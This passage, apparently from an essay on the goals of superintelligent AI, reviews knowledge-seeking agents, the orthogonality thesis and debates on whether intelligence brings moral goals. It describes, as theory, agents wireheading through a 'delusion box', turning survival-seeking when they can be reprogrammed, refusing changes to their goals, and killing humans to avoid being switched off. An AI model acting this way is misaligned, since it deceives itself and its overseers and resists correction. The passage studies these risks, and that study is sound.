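The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the actions that it expects to leave the least total weight on the remaining programs by then. For example, suppose three programs remain, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The heaviest program predicts that a lamp will turn red if the agent presses a blue button, and the other two predict green. All three predict red if it presses a yellow button. Pressing blue leaves a total weight of 1/2 whichever color appears, while pressing yellow leaves 1, so the agent presses blue.

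This works only in a world without chance. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau admitted that his 2011 agent might watch television static forever. Each new pattern of static rules out the programs that predicted a different one, so the agent treats it as knowledge.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by allowing hypotheses that involve chance and rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs. Let *w*(ν | *h*) be the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis ν after history *h*. If it then makes new observations *h*′, its information gain is

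IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | hh′) log [w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h)]

and it chooses the actions with the highest expected gain. In a world without chance, this agent and the 2011 one have the same goal, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Suppose the agent has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it tosses the coin and sees tails, it knows that the coin is fair and has gained one bit. If it sees heads, the probability of two heads rises to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 1/4, so the expected gain from one toss is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is sure that the coin is fair, the results of further tosses are noise, and it gains nothing from them.

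However often the agent tosses this coin, it can't expect to gain more than one bit in total, because it was only unsure between two equally likely possibilities. In general, it can't expect to gain more information than the uncertainty it starts with. If that uncertainty is finite, its goal is satiable in the "almost fully" sense. But the agent is uncertain about its whole environment, which in our case might include every star and every grain of sand, so a finite amount could still be enormous.

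The 2013 agent also has little reason to build puzzle boxes. Once it is nearly sure that a box picks its keys at random, it can learn little from the encrypted zeros or the key about which hypothesis is true, much as it learns little from flipping a fair coin.

A knowledge-seeking agent, as formally defined, would not care about mathematics. The definitions assume unlimited computing power, so the agent can work out every consequence of a hypothesis at once. It learns nothing from the billionth digit of pi, because it could already have computed it. It would learn much more from a new telescope. Schmidhuber's theory allows for mathematical discovery because his learner is limited and can have all the data it needs without yet seeing the pattern. A knowledge-seeking agent might value mathematics too if someone defined a version with limited computing power.

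### When agents can falsify their own inputs

In 2011 Ring and Orseau studied agents that can falsify their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world that lets the agent replace its observations with whatever it likes, and asked how four ideal agents would use it.

An agent that wants reward signals would set the box to show the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau calculate that it would do so once it thought the probability that the box existed was above 1/(2 − *r̄*), if not sooner, where *r̄* is the average reward it could expect without the box. If *r̄* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

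A goal-seeking agent would also use the box if its goal depended only on its observations. For instance, if the goal were to see a certificate that Goldbach's conjecture is true, the agent could make the box display one. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make the box show something very predictable, and so blind itself to the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent was the only one that would not keep using the box. It already knows what it has told the box to show, so it can't learn anything from seeing it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into the world because it would already have that knowledge. To learn more, the agent has to look at the world behind the box, which remains uncertain.

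Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a full proof. The argument covers an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works when it plans, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. The result was also for the 2011 version, which noise could distract. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one could well call staring at static a kind of self-delusion.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. The reward-seeking agent now behaved like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaved as expected, but the threat of death made it "somewhat more timorous". A timid superintelligence might avoid dangers or remove them, and the difference would matter a great deal to any humans it considered dangerous.

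This result makes the knowledge-seeking agent more attractive to a designer because the agent works as intended, but that isn't obviously good for anyone else. A self-deluding agent may want little from the outside world apart from the safety of its box. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment, so it has more reasons to interfere with the outside world.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

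Curious agents have to try things, and some actions can't be undone. In 2008 Schmidhuber explicitly set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about that possibility.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and don't know how their environment works. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, with probability 1. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't escape still meets it by doing as well as possible inside the pit.

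The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to almost maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any event *E* will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Roughly, an event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

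If *E* is the agent's destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only need to be optimal on average over time.

The proof works because the agent can never rule out that its next attempt at something will lead to maximal reward. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge ninety-nine times and gained nothing. In some computable environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the hundredth jump leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment can't ignore that one, so it has to jump again. The same reasoning applies after the hundredth jump, and to anything else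 it could try. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing *E*, the chance of avoiding *E* for 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

Since *E* can be any event that would appear in the agent's history, *E* could be human extinction. Such an agent would either cause or witness our extinction, or permanently lose any recognisable chance of causing it. Losing that chance might be very good for us, for instance if we had locked the agent up securely.

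But this doesn't show that every curious superintelligence would kill us. The theorem describes what happens in unlimited time, and it applies only to agents that are certain to do well eventually in every computable environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two options. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never give a reward. Trying the second option at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sensibly stays with the first option.

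Knowledge-seeking agents may be careful too. Orseau and colleagues show that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. But what counts as a trap depends on the agent. If an experiment killed every human but left the agent's instruments running, the agent could still study the rest of the universe. Its caution would protect us only if it would lose more knowledge from our deaths than it could gain from the experiment.

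Cohen and colleagues suggest letting a mentor, perhaps a human, do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn enough from what the mentor does. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This approach is only as safe as the mentor, and it gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best course of action. A superintelligence built this way would also have to leave some questions unanswered because no human was willing to try the experiment.

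### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas has a term for human welfare. Compression progress depends on a model, a history and a number of bits. Knowledge-seeking depends on a set of hypotheses and their probabilities. Humans can appear in the history as data, or in the hypotheses as part of the environment, but they have no special status there. The agent would be indifferent to any change to the world that left its expected learning the same, even one that made a billion people miserable.

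Such an agent might leave us alone or find us worth studying. Schmidhuber has predicted that AIs will mostly ignore humans, but that doesn't follow from his formula alone.

His general framework lets a designer add human welfare. The agent's total reward can combine the reward for compression progress with an external reward, for example by adding the two, and the agent is "purely creative" only if the external reward is always zero. Suppose a designer used the external reward to score human welfare from 0 to 1 at each step. A single box of encrypted zeros would then earn the agent almost as much reward as a million steps of perfect human welfare, so the designer would need to weight the two rewards very carefully. The agent would also receive the welfare score as a signal, and Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would use the delusion box to set that signal to 1.

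## Whether high intelligence brings intellectual or hostile goals

Some people expect a very intelligent machine to want power, while others expect it to outgrow crude aims and take up refined ones, such as mathematics and music. Both groups infer the machine's goals from its abilities.

### The wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Pinker treats intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that intelligence and ambition go together in humans because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. LeCun points out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another, and that the people who most want power are not usually the cleverest.

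Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that our appetite for wealth and status descends from the pecking orders that social animals formed as they competed for scarce resources. AI systems have a different history, because people keep the ones that are useful. Heylighen thinks this makes them more likely to flatter their users than to overthrow them.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to be bent on conquest, but it depends on how people build the machine. The researcher Paul Christiano suggested, as one of several possibilities, that competition could return inside the machine. He did so in a discussion under *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A large AI might contain many processes, and the ones best at spreading might spread unless something constantly held them back. Systems whose only goal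 was more influence could then have an advantage.

The standard argument for AI risk doesn't require an AI to want to dominate us. Bostrom's version rests on instrumental convergence, not on human-like drives. An AI that calculates pi would get no satisfaction from our submission, but it might still take things we need as a means to its goal. Pinker and LeCun therefore refute a claim that Bostrom doesn't make. Their premise that a wish to dominate must come from something other than intelligence also counts against the hope that intelligence would bring refined goals, since the same would be true of a love of mathematics.

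### Correct heaps of pebbles

The idea that a superior mind would outgrow crude aims is harder to give up, because most of us agree about which aims are crude. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species with the same difficulty, the Pebblesorters, who care only about putting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They all feel that 13 is correct and 8 is absurd, but they can't say why. A leader called Biko once proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his people needed centuries to see that it wasn't. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, though the Pebblesorters can't see this, and neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime.

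The Pebblesorters, a fictional species that cares about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, are about to build an AI, and most of them aren't worried. They think a mind the size of a planet would see at once that a heap of 8 is wrong, and that a mind too stupid to see this would be too stupid to be dangerous. Their history seems to support them, since more intelligent civilisations have agreed about larger heaps, while their nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a mistaken 9.

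A superintelligence would recognise prime numbers faster than any Pebblesorter, but it would have no more reason to build prime heaps than we have. We are reasoning like the Pebblesorters when we expect a superintelligence to see that calculating pi forever is silly. It could predict that we would find this silly and still go on calculating.

One reader of the story objected that an AI told to make "correct" heaps would work out that its makers meant prime ones. The AI probably would, but this only helps if it already wants to do what they meant. Someone who thinks certain values bind every mind that understands them will also say the story begs the question, because it assumes there is nothing more to a correct heap than being prime and pleasing Pebblesorters.

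Even if a mind with crude aims could pursue refined ones using very few resources, it would have no reason to do so unless it cared about them. In *Orthogonality*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with a story about birds who want a prime number of stones in their nests. One bird argues that advanced aliens could spare a few stones for correct nests. Another replies that the small number of stones is irrelevant if nothing in the aliens wants the nests. Likewise, an AI that only wanted to calculate pi could keep a string quartet and lose only a few digits, but it would gain nothing it wanted.

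### The argument for orthogonality

The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis but doesn't argue for it. Arguments for it often begin with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The belief that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. Suppose an AI that wants digits of pi learns everything about Bach, including why people love him. On Hume's view, it has gained many beliefs but no motive to play a fugue. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An AI might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

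Arbital illustrates the thesis by supposing that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would study metallurgy, build factories and keep ourselves fed. Another mind could do the same reasoning without being paid, because it wanted paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that such a mind is possible, and the strong form is that it would not need to be any less efficient or more convoluted than one that made paperclips for the money. The same argument applies to a mind that wanted to calculate digits of pi.

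Such a mind also has a reason not to change its goal. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wanted digits would judge a plan to make itself love fugues by how many digits would result. If it expected 10^40 digits by staying as it was and 10^39 after the change, it would reject the plan, even if it correctly predicted that its future self would be glad of the change.

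Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this so that they would trade with it. It might drop part of its goal because storing that part took more resources than it was worth. Or it might have wanted all along to become more compassionate. In these cases the agent changes because of something it already wants, not because it has noticed that its goal is crude.

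Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show directly that these agents can exist. He starts with Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which works with any reward signal. If we can measure progress towards a goal, we can turn it into a reward for AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But suppose an agent with unlimited resources had the goal G, and designed a machine that could exist in our universe and would achieve G as well as possible. That machine would be a highly intelligent agent pursuing G. Someone who thinks that no such agent can exist therefore has to accept some surprising claims:

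- The unlimited designer would fail.
- A human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy it if it didn't succeed.
- No course of training would ever produce such an agent, and neither would evolution.

Armstrong's working definition of a goal mostly answers the objection that the best machine for producing digits of pi might love mathematics in general and produce digits only as a by-product. He counts an outcome as an agent's goal if the agent reaches it from very different starting positions. A machine that turned to group theory whenever it lost interest in the digits would fail this test, and it wouldn't be the best machine for producing digits either.

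Armstrong does exclude some goals, such as those that refer to the agent's own intelligence. One of his examples is the goal of proving the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of oneself. Roughly, a reasoner's Gödel statement is a truth that the reasoner can't prove, so becoming more intelligent only changes which statement the agent has to prove.

Arbital argues that a strange preference need not interfere with anything else a mind does. A mind that wanted paperclips could do arithmetic as well as anyone, but one that believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount its fuel and build bad bridges. This is Arbital's answer to critics who might object that if the variety of possible minds shows that some superintelligence wants paperclips, it also shows that some superintelligence believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

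### From possible to likely

None of this makes a superintelligence likely to want paperclips or unlikely to want proofs. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any method of growing AIs will make some goals easier to instil than others. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that people who use the thesis may switch between a "true-but-useless" version and a "useful-but-implausible" one.

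Geraschenko has a point about at least one of the arguments. Arbital notes that if specifying a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so as many chances for the claim "some mind wants G" to be true. Geraschenko replied that one might as well expect some integer to have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers, yet mathematicians can prove that none does. There might also be theorems that limit what powerful minds can want, though he didn't offer one.

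Christiano thought a complicated goal might take up slightly more of a system's resources than a simple one. He imagined a race between two projects whose productivity varied randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time, so a small failure of orthogonality might not matter much. Any advantage would go to simple goals, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible, rather than to refined ones such as pursuing deep mathematics, because nobody has yet written down what makes mathematics deep.

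Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so people who build AI will have to work on the goals separately. His examples of intelligent people with bad goals include two gifted mathematicians: Oswald Teichmüller, who was a Nazi, and Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs.

### Would it keep a goal as simple as pi?

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, debates the thesis with Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI. Goertzel grants that the thesis may be true in principle but asks why anyone should care. He proposes an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, arguing that in the actual world a mind's intelligence will be strongly correlated with the goals it is likely to have.

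Goertzel's main example is Bostrom's pi-calculating AI. He considers calculating pi an unlikely goal for a superintelligence because it is a simple operation that doesn't require superintelligence. If somebody built a superintelligence with this goal and connected it to the real world, he would expect it to end up with a different, "less idiotic" goal.

Muehlhauser couldn't see why a system would decide its goal was stupid and change it when it had an instrumental reason to keep it. He said a machine with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. Goertzel replied that "optimising" might be a poor description of what a superhuman mind does. He compared it to a dog that might see a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of human life.

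If Goertzel means that the AI would examine its goal and reject it, Muehlhauser's reply is good, because the AI would have to reject the goal by some standard, and its only standard is digits of pi. But Goertzel may mean that the real world is too messy for an AI ever to acquire such a clean goal. Muehlhauser's reply doesn't address this, because an AI can only protect a goal it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce complicated goals that nobody intended. Unlike Goertzel, they see no reason why such goals should be sensible, and his argument doesn't give one. Goertzel admitted at the end of the exchange that his hope of raising a benevolent AI rested more on intuition than on argument, and said the same of the other side's fears.

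Computing pi could keep a superintelligence busy even though the program is short. Anyone who wants as many digits as possible has to design better chips, find power for them and keep everything running for a very long time. A reader of the exchange pointed out that humans already spend happy careers on pi, proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building computers to run them.

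### Knowledge and values that develop together

Heylighen proposes a mechanism that would make something like Goertzel's thesis true. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers. No computer could evaluate them all, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks that it uses its values to decide what to ignore. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together for this reason.

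Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn what is relevant from human writing. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone asked such a model to design a paperclip factory, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. An AI that judged everything by a single goal would have no such guidance. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of possibilities, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

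But a filter can also serve a single goal. Chess programs face the same astronomical number of possible games, and they beat every human by examining only the moves that seem likely to help them win. Heylighen would answer that chess has fixed rules and the real world doesn't. Yet he describes our tastes and fears as stand-ins for one criterion, evolutionary fitness. If selection for fitness could produce filters that work in the real world, training a machine to compute digits of pi might do so too, and those filters need not include kindness or a love of Bach. He could fairly reply that this training wouldn't produce a mind that wanted only digits, just as evolution didn't produce humans who want only children. That would be a good reason to expect the machine to have a messy mix of goals, but it wouldn't show that those goals would be like ours.

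His argument is more convincing for language models, since they learn facts and values from the same texts. An AI built this way will probably know what people value and will often act accordingly. But it could know this without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could get full marks in an ethics exam and still act only to make tiny titanium cubes. Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own and get them from their users. If so, the same model could serve a poet's goals and then a pi enthusiast's, which seems close to orthogonality.

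If Heylighen is right, a contemplative intellect is about as unlikely as a paperclip maximiser. People write about food, family, money and football as well as theorems, so an AI that absorbed all their values would have goals beyond understanding and beauty.

### Must a capable mind be curious?

A more modest argument for intellectual goals is that they help with discovery. Curious animals find food and dangers that others miss, and mathematicians use their sense of beauty to guess which ideas will work. A superintelligence would have to be good at making discoveries, so perhaps it would have to be curious and love beauty too.

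Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page that accompanies their book, that an agent can investigate things because it expects the answers to improve its decisions, even if it doesn't enjoy investigating. This expected improvement is called the value of information.

Suppose an AI that wants only digits of pi has to choose a method for its next run. Method A will produce 100 trillion digits. Method B will produce 160 trillion if a certain conjecture in number theory is true and 20 trillion if it is false, and the AI considers these equally likely. The expected yield of B is 90 trillion, so the AI would choose A if it had to decide now. If it settled the conjecture first, it would choose B if the conjecture was true and A if it was false. Its expected yield would then be

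½ × 160 + ½ × 100 = 130 trillion digits

so the information is worth 30 trillion digits. If settling the conjecture uses computing time worth 10 trillion digits, the AI will do it, and may produce some very fine number theory along the way. If it costs 40 trillion, the AI won't. And if B could never produce more than 90 trillion digits, the AI would choose A whatever the answer was, so the conjecture would be worth nothing to it, however beautiful.

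In this example the AI knows how the answer would be useful, but often nobody knows that. Hardy, for example, saw no military use for number theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an odd patch of dirt that turns out to hide treasure. They reply that a mind can notice how often odd things have proved useful in the past and set aside resources to investigate them. If one anomaly in a thousand has led to a gain of 50 trillion digits, then a new anomaly is worth about 50 billion digits, and the AI should investigate it if doing so means giving up fewer digits than that.

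Such estimates might be poor for unprecedented discoveries, in which case a mind curious about everything might do better. But as Arbital notes, anyone who says this claims to know a better policy than the agent does. If spending a tenth of its time on idle questions would serve its goals, a superintelligence could do so for that reason. Human curiosity is also not a very high standard. People were long satisfied with the theory that Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students find the true explanation boring.

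The same reply applies to beauty. If short or symmetrical proofs tend to lead to further results, an AI can look for them for that reason, just as a chess player can protect her pawns without being fond of them. Calculating explicitly which ideas are promising might be too hard, so the AI might rely on a quick sense of it instead. But it could use that sense without wanting beautiful proofs for their own sake.

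Once there is little left to learn, an agent that values knowledge only as a means will behave differently from one that loves it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy on trying new recipes, and it would look inventive throughout. When further experiments were no longer worthwhile, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never try another recipe.

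### Curiosity left over from training

A superintelligence might value curiosity for its own sake even if it didn't need to be curious. Evolution favoured curiosity because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, but some people devote their lives to studying prime numbers and have no children. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training might turn some of an AI's useful strategies into final goals in the same way.

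Suppose developers reward an AI for solving problems that require exploration. One version explores because it expects the answers to be useful, and another explores because it likes finding things out. As long as exploring leads to solutions, both versions earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't make training more likely to produce one than the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a basic drive of this kind might later replace it with a value-of-information calculation, which doesn't waste time on useless puzzles. That seems right if the AI cares more about other things. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would not regard the puzzles as a waste, and it would have the same reason for refusing the change as Gandhi has for refusing the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure for efficiency to AIs that don't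 otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way. The argument that an AI would keep the goal of calculating pi therefore also suggests that it would keep an accidental love of discovery.

So training might produce intellectual goals even though intelligence alone does not. But a human mathematician might not recognise those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that an AI would lack human-style curiosity than that it would lack curiosity of any kind. They imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, including code that uses memory elegantly and a kind of symmetry that humans don't particularly care about. It might find our best theorems dull. Even if one of its 200 desires was much like our love of mathematics, the other 199 would also affect how it treated humans.

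## Whether understanding would make it moral

The Pebblesorters' AI could understand prime heaps perfectly and still have no reason to build one. Many philosophers think morality is different. On their view, someone who really understands why cruelty is wrong has a reason to avoid it, whatever else she wants, and a superintelligence would understand this better than anyone. The argument that understanding would make such a mind safe has four premises:

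- There are moral truths that do not depend on what anybody wants.
- A mind that can master mathematics can discover them.
- A mind that discovers them will want to act on them more than it wants anything else.
- They forbid killing humans or taking away their control over their future.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent confident of all four (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41).

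In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) uses the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the idea that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that it will then act on them. Philosophers dispute every part of this idea. Häggström is sceptical of it, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

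### Moral truths and mathematical truths

The comparison with mathematics supports the claims that moral truths exist and that a machine could find them. Nobody has seen the number 7, yet 7 is prime and would still be prime if everyone wished otherwise. If we accept truths like this, we can't reject moral truths just because we can't observe them. Mathematicians also find truths mostly by thinking, which a superintelligence would do very well. It would be odd if it could work out how the primes are distributed but not that torturing people for fun is wrong.

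Mathematicians settle most of their disagreements by proof, and every proof starts from axioms. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to that line. In hyperbolic geometry, there are infinitely many. If either geometry contains a contradiction, so does the other. A superintelligence could master both without rejecting either, because they describe different kinds of space.

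Suppose one mind starts from the principle that everyone's suffering matters equally, and another from the principle that only its own suffering matters. Each can work out the consequences of its principle without contradicting itself. Being better at proofs would help them draw conclusions, but it wouldn't help them choose which principle to start from. Mathematicians can study two incompatible geometries without choosing between them, but acting can require a choice between the two principles. If there is enough electricity for a hospital or a computer but not both, somebody has to decide which gets it. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that questions about what to do can stay open even after we have settled all the facts.

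One answer is that we test moral principles against particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, much as mathematicians have sometimes chosen axioms. This makes a set of views more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets, and the one a mind reaches could depend on where it began. A mind that had learned from human writing might begin with views close to ours, but one that had only ever cared about digits of pi might end up with coherent views in which humans didn't matter.

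### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who worry about superintelligence have forgotten that intelligent beings can reflect on their goals. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

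Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. When people imagine an AI escaping human control, they imagine it having general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

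Müller and Cannon think the argument can't rely on either general intelligence or purely instrumental intelligence throughout. General intelligence includes the ability to question goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that beating her isn't the point, and let her win. Purely instrumental intelligence is too narrow. A chess program has no information about anything outside the board, so it can't be dangerous unless it can also reason about things beyond the game, such as the possibility that somebody might unplug it.

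Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program for the board game Go, far better than any that exists. People who worry about AI expect such a program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

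Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program could consider whether some things matter more than Go, since a superintelligence can consider anything that we can, but it might conclude that nothing does. Intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods, which is why a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

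Häggström adds that an AI that wants paperclips would nearly always keep that goal, for the same reason that an AI that wants digits of pi would refuse to start loving fugues. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The paperclip maker agrees to the change because that will leave more paperclips in existence.

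This answers the charge that the standard argument is invalid, since both premises can use the same notion of intelligence. It doesn't settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which would be false if moral truths could overturn any goal.

Müller and Cannon can fairly point out that humans reflect on their goals, change them and act on the change. But humans have many goals, and they often judge one by another. A man who quits a career in finance because he never sees his children already cared about them. A mind with a single final goal has nothing else to judge it by. A contemplative intellect might have a few final goals, such as understanding and beauty, and could reflect on how to balance them without ever becoming kind.

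### Indifference to Tuesdays

The best defence of the view that intelligent minds would converge on moral goals starts from an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is just a label on the calendar. When the day comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone.

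This man has made no factual mistake and may plan brilliantly, yet most people think he is being irrational. If they are right, rationality includes more than knowing the facts and choosing efficient means, and a good enough reasoner can also see that some things are not worth wanting.

The defender then argues that a superintelligence would reason well about morality, because it couldn't get far in the world if it reasoned well about only a few subjects. It would see that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is arbitrary, and then perhaps that the difference between its own good and everyone else's is arbitrary too. Humans give some reason for hope, since evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, yet we have used them to question many of the instincts it gave us. A hostile AI would also have to understand our moral philosophy extremely well to deceive us, and it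 would be strange if it never applied any of that understanding to its own goals.

Someone could agree that the man is irrational and still doubt that a superintelligence would be any different. Weighing evidence, avoiding contradictions and planning well may be separate skills from recognising what is worth wanting, and Parfit's man has the first three without the last. Parfit used the example to argue that our reasons for acting don't all come from our desires, not to show that clever people lose their silly desires. Anyone who assumes that a superintelligence must have all four skills has assumed what the argument was meant to prove.

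As the defender may reply, reasoning seems to do more than tidy up our existing beliefs, because it sometimes lets us grasp something new. But any process that produces capable minds will tend to remove faults like believing that 2 + 2 = 5, because they lead to failure elsewhere. A mind that didn't care about Tuesdays would fail only at sparing itself pain on Tuesdays, so ability alone gives us little reason to expect that indifference to disappear.

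### The person who knows and does not care

Even if a superintelligence discovers that killing people is wrong, it still has to care. Motivational internalism is the view that judging an act right necessarily gives some motive to do it. This view is somewhat plausible. If a friend said an argument had convinced her that she ought to give to charity, but she showed no inclination to give even when she could easily do so, you might wonder whether she had meant it.

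The usual counterexample is the amoralist, someone who makes sincere moral judgements and is unmoved by them. A retired thief, for example, might be able to say exactly which of his thefts were wrong and why robbing a widow was worse than robbing a bank, but never have cared. David Brink, who emphasised this figure in the 1980s, thought that we can easily imagine such a person and that internalists are wrong to say he is impossible.

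Internalists often reply that the thief isn't really judging his thefts to be wrong, only reporting that other people call them wrong. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words without mistakes. People still disagree about whether she has fully mastered the words.

This reply may save internalism, but it doesn't support the safety argument. If a mind must care in order to make a moral judgement, then a superintelligence that doesn't care hasn't made one, however accurately it can predict ours. It could still know everything about right and wrong that we could test, and the definition of superintelligence guarantees only that kind of knowledge. Internalism would therefore give us no reason to expect the machine to behave morally.

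Smith's own version of internalism is weaker. It holds that moral judgements motivate people in so far as they are practically rational, which allows for someone who is too depressed to do what she thinks right. Whether a superintelligence would have to be practically rational in this sense is much the same question as whether it would have to care about pain on future Tuesdays, which the man in Parfit's example does not.

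Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But an AI could lack moral motives and still have others, just as the thief had plenty of reasons to steal. Internalism also implies only that moral insight brings some motive, whereas the safety argument works only if that motive is strong enough to outweigh a desire for more mathematics.

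### What the moral truths might require

The 2015 essay *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, challenges the assumption that morality favors humans. People who hope a superintelligence will discover morality usually make this assumption. The essay contrasts Hume's view of motivation with that of Kantians, who think rational beings' desires will converge as they learn more.

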